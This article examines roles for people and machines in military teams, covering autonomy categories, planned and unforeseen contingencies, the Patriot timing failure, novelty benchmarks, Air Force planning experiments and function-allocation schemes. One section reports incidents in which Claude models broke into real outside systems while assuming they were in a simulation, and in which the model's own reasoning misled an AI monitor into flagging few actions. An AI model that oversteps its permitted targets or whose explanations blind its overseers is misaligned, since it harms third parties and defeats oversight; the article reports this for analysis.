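# Human Roles in Military Human-Machine Teams When Events Follow the Plan and When They Do Not

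## Human-machine teams and the two kinds of contingency

A human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that depend on each other to complete a shared task. In armed forces, the machine may be a drone, the computer that controls a missile battery, or a program that sorts surveillance footage. Armed forces usually give the machine tasks they can specify in advance and rely on people to handle situations nobody foresaw. They are now building whole organisations around such systems. The Pentagon plans to have a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

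### What makes it a team

Writers disagree about what counts as a human-machine team. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) includes only people, machines, their interactions, and the interfaces through which they interact. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, set a stricter standard that includes two-way communication, a shared picture of the situation, and tasks that pass back and forth as the work requires. They test it on a case now common in war, in which an operator flies a drone, image-recognition software picks out a target, and the operator drops a payload on it or passes the location to the artillery. The British defence ministry describes teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics, which would cover this case. Rickli and colleagues regard it as a person using an advanced tool. They consider the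 "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and takes tasks from its pilot, closer to a team but still short of one.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, use feedback to distinguish a human-machine team from ordinary use of a machine. A gunner can predict what an artillery piece will do, barring accidents, and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the gunner must take into account. In contrast, the output of an uncrewed aircraft that classifies targets changes what the operator does next, just as the operator's orders limit what the aircraft does. This distinction is probably the most useful one if the concern is surprises, because feedback allows them to come from either side. The machine can behave in a way the operator did not expect, and the operator can send it somewhere its designers did not expect.

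The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate." He argues that it implies more than designers can deliver, and that "supertool" would make it clearer that the person remains in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* discusses this objection but keeps the word. It points out that soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals, and that calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility.

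Remote control and full autonomy both fall outside the definition. Under pure remote control, a person continuously steers the vehicle from somewhere else, and the machine only carries out commands. Under full autonomy, as Kaushal and colleagues use the term, people design and start the machine, then play no further part. Few military systems fit either description exactly. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, but the aircraft can fly itself when the radio link breaks. It helps to ask, as the National Academies committee does, from whom a machine is autonomous and to do what. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into a "safe mode" when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy for that act but may have none for anything else.

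### Who approves, and who can stop it

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action until that person approves it, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself unless the person stops it. In the second arrangement, which engineers also call supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether because they are distracted or because the radio has failed. An attack then goes ahead if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in the loop.

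US policy sorts weapons differently, by who selects the target. The categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026:

- A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
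- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The fit is imperfect for "fire and forget" missiles, which count as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the target before launch, but which then home in on it by themselves and may be impossible to call back. The operator's approval therefore has to cover everything that happens during the flight.

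Much therefore depends on what the operator selected. The Department of Defense definition counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, the machines are arguably selecting targets, and the enemy's movement has turned a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

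Weapons that fit the autonomous category have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters. More systems could now fit more than one category. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, could fit all three. Running on the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets, coordinate as a group and carry out a whole mission by themselves. An Altius that did so with nobody able to intervene would be an autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, which makes it operator-supervised. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that, in the field, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack each target the drone finds. That puts the operator in the loop and makes the weapon, as used, semi-autonomous. The airframe is the same in all three cases,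 and only the settings and the crew's procedures differ.

The Department of Defense applies its approval rules for autonomous weapons to a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, whichever mode the crew uses. A crew can therefore use a weapon in semi-autonomous mode even though the approval rules treat it as autonomous.

### One mission, two kinds of trouble

Suppose a crew sends an armed drone to strike an ammunition store at the edge of a town, and the radio link fails halfway there. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* explains that a drone that loses its control link follows pre-programmed procedures until the link returns or the flight ends safely. Typically it flies to a holding point, circles there for a while, and then heads for a place where it can land. The lost link is a *planned contingency*, a departure from the expected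 course of events that someone foresaw and prepared a response for.

People have their own lines in that script. An accident report published by the Department of Defense describes the crew of an MQ-9A that was preparing to land. The crew updated the start point of the "emergency mission", the route stored for such cases, and tried to send it to the aircraft. On final approach the ground station stopped receiving data, because another MQ-9A on the ground was transmitting at high power. About a minute later the crew cut its own transmission to the aircraft, as the emergency procedure prescribed. Nobody needed to have foreseen interference from a parked drone. The procedure covered the symptom, a lost signal, whatever the cause. (The flight ended in an accident all the same.)

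In a second version of the mission, the radio works, but when the drone reaches the ammunition store, a market has opened in the lane beside it. The planners chose the hour because the lane had been empty on previous mornings. The designers built software that recognises buildings and vehicles but gave it no rule about market stalls. This is an *unanticipated contingency*, an event for which neither the designers nor the planners prepared a response. Nothing in the drone's program reacts to the market, so the attack continues unless someone intervenes. A person has to notice the stalls, realise what they mean for the strike, and devise a response, such as waiting, approaching from another side or sending the drone home.

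A contingency counts as planned if someone prepared for it and unanticipated if no one did, and how strange the event is has little to do with it. The market would have been a planned contingency if a planner had written "abort if more than five people are within 100 metres" and a person or a program could have done the counting.

Preparing for one kind of contingency can also make the other harder to handle. Some drones continue to the target when they lose the link to their operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight path and continue after losing the signal, Just Security reports. This is a sensible response to jamming, but in the attack on the ammunition store it would also remove the one person who might have seen the market.

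Military planners call their prepared alternatives branches and sequels. A *branch* is an option built into a plan in case circumstances change during the operation, such as orders for the crew to divert to a second ammunition store if cloud hides the first. A *sequel* is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends, such as a strike that headquarters has already drafted for the next day in case this one misses. Staffs can write as many of both as time allows, but each one is based on a possibility that someone anticipated.

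### Unanticipated by whom?

Every system has an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. *Brittleness* is a system's tendency to fail abruptly, often without warning, outside that envelope. In 2024, Rickli and colleagues still described AI-enabled military systems as relatively brittle, prone to surprising failures and vulnerable to spoofing (deception with false signals).

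Much older software can fail in the same way. Engineers originally designed the Patriot, an American air defence system, to stop Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf War of 1991 the US Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and kept the batteries in fixed positions. On February 25 the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

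GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a real number, and it had only 24 bits in which to do so. Each conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the time since the last restart. The radar therefore looked for the missile slightly to one side of where it was:

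| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the shift became too large for the system to track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. This kind of failure is hard to foresee because the error grows steadily, but tracking is lost only when the error reaches a threshold.

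Some Patriot users had evidence of the fault before the engineers responsible for the software knew about it. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to the Patriots under their control, but American commanders had refused to, for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On February 11 the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which confirmed the problem and released corrected software on February 16. The office now knew more about the fault than users did. On February 21 it warned them that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, but gave no number of hours. Army officials told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to matter. Turning the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

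The drift was a planned contingency for the project office, which already had a response on its way. The crew had a vague warning and did not know that its battery had passed the limit days before. The original designers had never expected anyone to use the system like this. Sorting events into "foreseen" and "unforeseen" can easily hide such differences. The Department of Defense, for example, lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of weapon failure without specifying who failed to anticipate them. If nobody foresaw the event, someone has to improvise, but if the engineers foresaw it and the crew did not, a clear message would have been enough.

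### The premise

The usual argument for combining people and machines is comparative advantage. Kaushal and colleagues write that machines often do better at work that needs speed, precision, repetition or very large amounts of data, while people generally do better where context and creative exploration matter. On this argument, armed forces should delegate as much as possible to machines and move people to "the boundaries of machine capabilities".

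This is an empirical claim that may be right but could be wrong in several places. Machines may cope with more novelty than it implies, and newer AI does better here than older automation did. People may cope with less, particularly when they must act suddenly after hours of watching a screen. The plan also requires someone to know where the boundary is, and the crew at Dhahran did not. The National Academies committee expects a human-AI team to outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

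Accident records include cases that one would not expect from the premise. In August 2023 an MQ-9 lost the signal from its ground station just as it touched down, and began the go-around (an aborted landing followed by a climb) programmed for a lost link. This was a planned contingency, but the crew also had a part in it. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that the crew overlooked a warning, the pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings. The aircraft stalled. The pilot recognised the stall but made it worse by over-correcting, and the drone hit the runway.

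## How well machines handle what they were and were not prepared for

A drone's lost-link routine works because its designers could specify it completely. When the signal stops, the drone follows a stored route, and the routine succeeds if the drone lands safely. Decisions that can be specified this fully suit a machine regardless of how intelligent it is.

Machines do well at tasks they were prepared for partly because they are fast. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that in missile defence, the interceptor and its target move so fast that involving a person adds delay and makes a hit less likely. A program also applies the same rule at the end of a night shift as at the start, and it can weigh many variables at once. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Air Force colonel John Ohlund on a bomber that can approach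 its target by several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences. With five routes, four refuelling plans, three ways of suppressing the defences and ten take-off times, there are 600 combinations. A computer can check the fuel and timing of all 600 in less time than a staff officer needs to check one.

However, the specification has to contain everything that matters. A route planner with no weather data will rank a path through a thunderstorm as highly as a clear one. *The machine as a partner*, a study that draws on work with virtual assistants for fighter pilots, adds that long drill or a checklist can "automate" people too. It argues that both kinds of automation work only in the situations they were meant for, and that their rigidity elsewhere can cause accidents.

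### How machines fail outside the envelope

Brittleness has several causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A rule-based program fails in the simplest way. It compares the situation with a list of cases and follows its default if none matches, so the drone at the ammunition store would carry on despite the market. If the default were to go home whenever anything unlisted appeared, the drone would spare the market but would also abort the mission for a stray cow. Engineers can at least look for such gaps by reading the program, and fixing one may take only one line of code.

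Engineers usually train image-recognition software on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. In effect, the software then assigns one of those labels to every picture, even one that resembles nothing in the training set. Good results on tanks in summer fields are therefore weak evidence that it will recognise tanks under snow. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test a system.

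The software often doesn't signal doubt about unfamiliar pictures, so a person may not know to check them. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores to percentages by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The percentages always add up to 100. Suppose the only labels are "truck", "tank" and "building", and a market stall with a canvas roof gets raw scores of 6, 1 and 1. The display then shows "truck, 98.7%" because the stall looks far more like a truck than like a tank or a building, but the figure doesn't measure whether the stall is any of the three.

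A machine can also identify everything correctly and still do the wrong thing because the reason for the task no longer applies. Suppose the enemy empties an ammunition store overnight and families from the town take shelter in it. The building still matches the stored image, so the drone destroys it. The planners wanted to deprive the enemy of ammunition, but the program contained only a building and its coordinates. Better sensors would not help unless the program also included the purpose of the strike. The assumptions behind a whole mode of operation can also stop being true, as happened in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries set up for heavy missile attack misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles.

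Finally, an enemy can deliberately look for all of these weaknesses. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot that could detect approaching people. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it so that engineers could improve the software. On the seventh day, the engineers parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree.

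The software had learned what walking people look like, and none of the Marines looked like that. They needed no knowledge of the algorithm, only a few days of watching the robot, and an enemy in a long war gets that too. Adding boxes and fir trees to the training pictures might have caught the same Marines the next day, but it would not have prepared the robot for their next idea. A human sentry would surely have noticed a giggling box. (People fall for decoys as well, of course, but usually for better ones.)

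### Teaching machines to notice novelty

In 2019 DARPA announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on how machines handle situations they were not prepared for. The announcement gave the example of a chess program that has to cope with a rule change in mid-game, such as rooks beginning to move like bishops. Some research teams invented such changes and kept them secret from the teams that built *agents*, programs that act in an environment. The agents played games such as Monopoly, a copy of Angry Birds, and CartPole, in which the player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. After some normal rounds, the game changed without notice. Evaluators then recorded whether the agent detected the change, how often it raised false alarms, and how well it played afterwards.

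*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes a CartPole agent with an explicit model of the game's physics. The agent compares the results of its actions with the model's predictions. If they differ too much, it tries changes to the model, such as stronger gravity or a heavier cart, until the predictions fit again. It recovered from one class of changes very quickly. Members of the same group later built similar agents for the Angry Birds copy and for a task in Minecraft. But people had to write the model for each game, and an agent could repair only what its model represented, so the CartPole agent had no way to discover that balancing the pole no longer mattered.

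### What newer models can do

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar environments. Each environment is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions. The player must find out by acting what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. Later levels recombine the mechanics in harder ways. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models, which do not need a hand-written model of each game, scored under 1%.

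The scoring explains part of that gap, because it rewards using few actions as well as completing levels. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more, and that a player's credit for a completed level depends on the square of the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the player used. A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit. A very low score can mean that a model never worked out the game, or that it did so only after many wasted actions.

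Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. In November the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, in results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

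Once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even when it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra reached this efficiency by writing itself compact notes on the rules, in a shorthand it invented for each game. This is strong evidence against the unqualified premise that machines can handle only what somebody has prepared them for.

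The test is weaker evidence about combat. Its games have fixed rules and reachable goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games wait while the player thinks, and a wasted move only loses points, whereas an enemy does not wait and a drone cannot learn what its weapon does to a market by trying it. The test also leaves out the harder part of the market case, because a player has to infer the goal the designers set, while the drone's operator has to ask whether the goal still makes sense. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely capable on hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants, which is a bad combination for this purpose.

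Models of this size normally run in data centres, so a drone that relies on one over a radio link loses the model when it loses contact with its human operator. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results comes from how the setup handles the model's memory, so a military buyer can't tell how well a product will handle unfamiliar situations just from knowing which model it uses.

### Planning battles against the clock

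The US Air Force has compared people and software on work closer to combat. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to DefenseScoop, each tested one function from a scheme that breaks command and control, or directing forces, into 52 specific choices.

The first was a two-week exercise, which the Air Force ran with its research laboratory and other partners, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). The Air Force said that AI sped up the work sevenfold without adding mistakes. The second concerned the choice of the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and a military team watched battle managers work without help, then had two weeks to build and test tools for the same job. In the third, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel and seven development teams tackled wider problems, such as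 moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. The figures for the later two come from Air Force officers:

| Experiment | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, wider battle plans | about 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | under a minute, 97% of plans workable for the best tool |

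Accounts of the quality of the AI's plans in DASH 2 differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. Speed makes this problem worse, since two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War also describes a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid before a proposed fix. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and finding them would take people with the expertise to spot a wrong sensor. According to the same article, a single adjustment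 to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, so the fault was easy to correct once somebody had found it.

In DASH 3, people struggled with unfamiliar problems while the software coped, which seems to contradict the premise, but the organisers had arranged for the people to struggle. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that they deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with tables of weapon statistics, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

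Before timing began, the company behind the 97% result had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could handle the problem. The comparison is also between the best tool and the human participants in general. The simulation did not fully include weather, the factor in Claude's example from DASH 2. Organisers announced its effects by hand, such as the closure of an airfield.

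DASH 3 is good evidence that software can absorb a lot of new material faster and more reliably than hurried people, if somebody prepares the material. It is much weaker evidence about surprises that arrive once a plan is under way. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting these plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In a later experiment, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) changed while the scenario was running. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but gives no scores comparing how well people and software handled them.

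### When a model misjudges where it is

Everyone at DASH understood that the battle was simulated. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models were wrong about whether they were in a simulation. During cybersecurity tests, they broke into outsiders' real computer systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

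In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The later assessment is harsher. The models had considerable evidence that the systems were real, and they tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue. One spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It eventually recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns from points in the record it carried on. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

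The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Investigators edited the record of the incident to make the signs that the system was real clearer, then restarted the model from that point. It acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was evidently able to recognise its situation, but it usually failed to do so while pursuing a task that this recognition would have ended. It faced both an unfamiliar input and a task that no longer served its purpose, and being better at solving puzzles would not obviously have helped.

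Anthropic found no single cause, but it suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt, because so much of their training takes place in one. This possibility is worrying for armed forces, which also train and test in simulation but want the machine to behave differently when the targets are real.

The incidents also show that a machine's own explanation can mislead the person or system supervising it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through an AI monitor of the kind it uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

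In a recreation of one type of faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The recreation was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean. It also stresses that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never hid what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, but military users may give orders to attack as part of their ordinary use.

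### Judging whether a situation is inside the envelope

Outside its operating envelope, a system may still work, but nobody has good grounds for relying on it. AI that copes well with novelty makes the boundary harder to notice, since ten successes outside the envelope can look just like ten successes inside it. A commander or crew can still ask some useful questions:

- When, where and in what circumstances is the function supposed to work? *The machine as a partner* calls this its "context of validity" and gives the example of a letter carrier, who covers one neighbourhood during working hours. For the Patriot battery at Dhahran, it would have included the number of hours since the last restart.
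- Did engineers test this configuration? New software, a different memory setup or a weaker radio link may make the old results irrelevant.
- What relevant facts does the machine not receive? For the DASH planners this could be the weather, and for the drone it was the market.
- Why did someone order the task, and does the reason still hold? This needs an answer from a person or system with newer information than the original order.
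- How long has the enemy been able to watch the system at work?
- Does any independent source agree with the machine? A high confidence figure or a persuasive explanation from the same machine does not count.

Testing cannot cover every combination of conditions, so nobody will know how a machine will perform in some of them. What to do then depends on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could catch it in time. Uncertainty may be tolerable in a planning tool if staff officers have time to check its drafts. For an armed drone on its way to an ammunition store, uncertainty is a good reason to require an operator's approval before the strike.

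## Dividing the work and writing planned responses

Whether to require an operator's approval before a strike is among the decisions involved in *function allocation*, the division of a task between people and machines. For a single drone, planners must also decide who or what steers, points the camera, identifies what the camera shows and chooses whether to attack. They must then decide what the drone does when it can't reach the person who has final authority.

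### Fitts's list

The best-known attempt at a general rule came from air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up a research plan for the American board that was developing new navigation equipment. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what people did better than machines, and the reverse. Their answer had 11 entries:

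| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
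| Inductive reasoning (from cases to a general rule) | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Armed forces still use the premise in the left-hand column. Fitts and colleagues argued that a machine has only the flexibility its designer built into it, while people will try many different solutions to one problem. They acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. Their evidence that people cope better with overload included the complete breakdown of automatic telephone exchanges in disasters. People who knew the business believed that human operators would have got at least some of the calls through.

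They also wisely limited the comparison to the machines of their day. A phone now stores more than any controller could recall, and GPT-6 Astra reasoned inductively to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The entry for judgment has held up better, at least in cases like the market beside the ammunition store.

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who takes it literally breaks the task into functions and gives each one to the person or machine that does it better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that automation changes the work that remains, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how people and machines can work well together.

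The ammunition store illustrates their point. Suppose software finds the right building faster and more reliably than an operator who searches the video. According to the list, the search should be automated. The operator then stops studying the video and misses the stalls they would have noticed while searching. Nobody had listed "notice anything odd in the lane" as a function, because operators did it in the course of searching.

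De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory that explains which functions designers automate, not as a design method. Even Jordan, one of its strongest critics, conceded in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct. Later methods consider more variables, but de Winter and Dodou find many of these methods narrow and tested only in laboratories. One needed a cognitive model, the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road just to set the time between messages to the driver.

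The defence works for the purpose it gives the list, because the list explains well enough why a drone has an autopilot. The list is much less help in deciding what the operator should still see and do once the autopilot is flying, and a team's ability to handle surprises depends heavily on that decision.

Fitts and colleagues saw part of this problem. They advised against having machines do the work while people watch for trouble, because people are bad at keeping watch. They preferred to have machines check people. For example, equipment would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

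### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000 the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the question of whether to automate a task with two narrower ones: which stage of the task, and how far? They divided a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level. For the attack on the ammunition store, the settings might look like this:

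| Stage | Work in this mission | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Pointing the camera and other sensors | Mostly machine |
| Information analysis | Labelling buildings and vehicles, predicting arrival time | Machine, with the original video still on the screen |
| Decision selection | Choosing to attack, wait or leave | Person, with suggestions from the machine |
| Action implementation | Flying the approach and releasing the weapon | Machine, after approval |

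The levels come from a ten-step scale that Sheridan had helped develop earlier. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. For the decision to attack, an operator in the loop therefore corresponds to level 5 or below, and an operator on the loop corresponds to about level 6.

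Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to judge each level of automation first by its effect on the person's performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They recommended high automation of decisions only where a mistake carries little risk.

A simulated targeting experiment gives some support for automating every targeting step except the last decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants did the tracking and monitoring by hand, and only the targeting could be automated. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it left the release to the pilot. Tracking was worst with no automation. Participants responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release than when the computer did everything,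 so keeping one decision seems to have helped them with a different task. However, the experiment measured tracking and monitoring, and a pilot can do both well without noticing that a target is wrong.

The stages are also less separate than they look in the table. If the software shows the operator a map with only the objects it has labelled, the operator still makes the decision, but the stalls are either missing from the map or shown as trucks. A designer who wants the operator to be able to reverse a decision has to make sure that the first two stages preserve the evidence for reversing it.

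Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, considers four stages too coarse. He breaks a mission into a tree of subtasks and gives the machine a separate grade of authority for each one:

- *Full*: the machine decides and acts, and need not report.
- *Inform*: it decides and acts, but has to report.
- *Override*: it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- *Approval*: it plans, and acts only after the supervisor agrees.
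- *Recommend*: it proposes a plan, and the supervisor chooses what to do and who does it.
- *Monitor*: the supervisor plans and acts, and the machine offers criticism.
- *None*: the supervisor delegates nothing.

In his example, a drone that flies over a target and photographs it might need approval to take off, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the photographs. He adds a limit on resources, because an assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who has to ask above $100. For an armed drone, the resources would include fuel and the number of weapons it may use. Specifying all this takes more work than choosing "in the loop" or "on the loop" for a whole aircraft, but it matches the decisions a crew has to make.

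### Moving the division during the mission

A division of work that suits the quiet flight out may not suit the attack. Either the software or the person can move it.

In a study by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, participants supervised air and ground vehicles in a simulated reconnaissance mission. They had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and spot changes on a display. Target-recognition software switched on automatically only when a participant began to miss changes. It reduced workload and improved change detection more than the same software did when it ran all the time.

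When tasks change hands, people may lose track of who is doing what. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (2018) lists keeping a shared understanding of the situation as one of the main technical problems in these handovers. If an operator thinks the software is still checking the lane after it has handed that job back, the operator is worse off than one who never had the software.

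Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, compare three designs for an F-35 fighter and a drone wingman facing enemy air defences. The designs differ in how much planners settle in advance. With fixed levels of automation, planners decide beforehand who does what. Under "mixed initiative", the pilot or the drone takes up a task when best placed to do it. In "coactive design", the pilot and drone keep each other informed about their state and next actions, and adjust continuously. On theoretical grounds, they favour fixed levels against a small, static defence and coactive design against a large, changing one.

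In ratings drawn from workshops with officers, fixed levels still scored "high" for coordination against a complicated air defence, while coactive design scored only "medium". The fixed levels took more work, because planners had to specify so much detail. Their rating fell to "medium" when the situation changed rapidly. These judgments are preliminary and not based on an experiment, but they suggest that a detailed plan can work in quite complex situations if the staff have time to write it and the enemy doesn't change things too quickly.

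*Playbook* delegation puts the person in charge of moving the division. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and trained players fill in the details. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes five ways to give a machine an instruction. Applied to the ammunition store, they would be:

- a goal, such as destroying the ammunition by any available means
- a plan, such as flying a given route and attacking the building at 6:00
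- something to avoid, such as flying over the town
- something to achieve on the way, such as photographing the lane first
- a policy, which ranks outcomes by how good or bad they are.

Whether a machine is given a goal or a plan matters when circumstances change. A machine with a goal has to achieve it or report that it can't, whereas one with a plan has to follow it, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't. If the enemy empties the store overnight, the plan is still feasible, so a machine following it has nothing to report. A machine with the goal would have to tell the operator that the goal had become impossible, if it could detect this.

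Miller's prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. If an operator chose "airfield denial", the software already contained the basic sequence of flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could then let the software complete the plan or specify more details, down to single waypoints. Five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The software reported when a target was too far away for the fuel. The prototype handled plans and things to achieve, but not yet goals or things to avoid.

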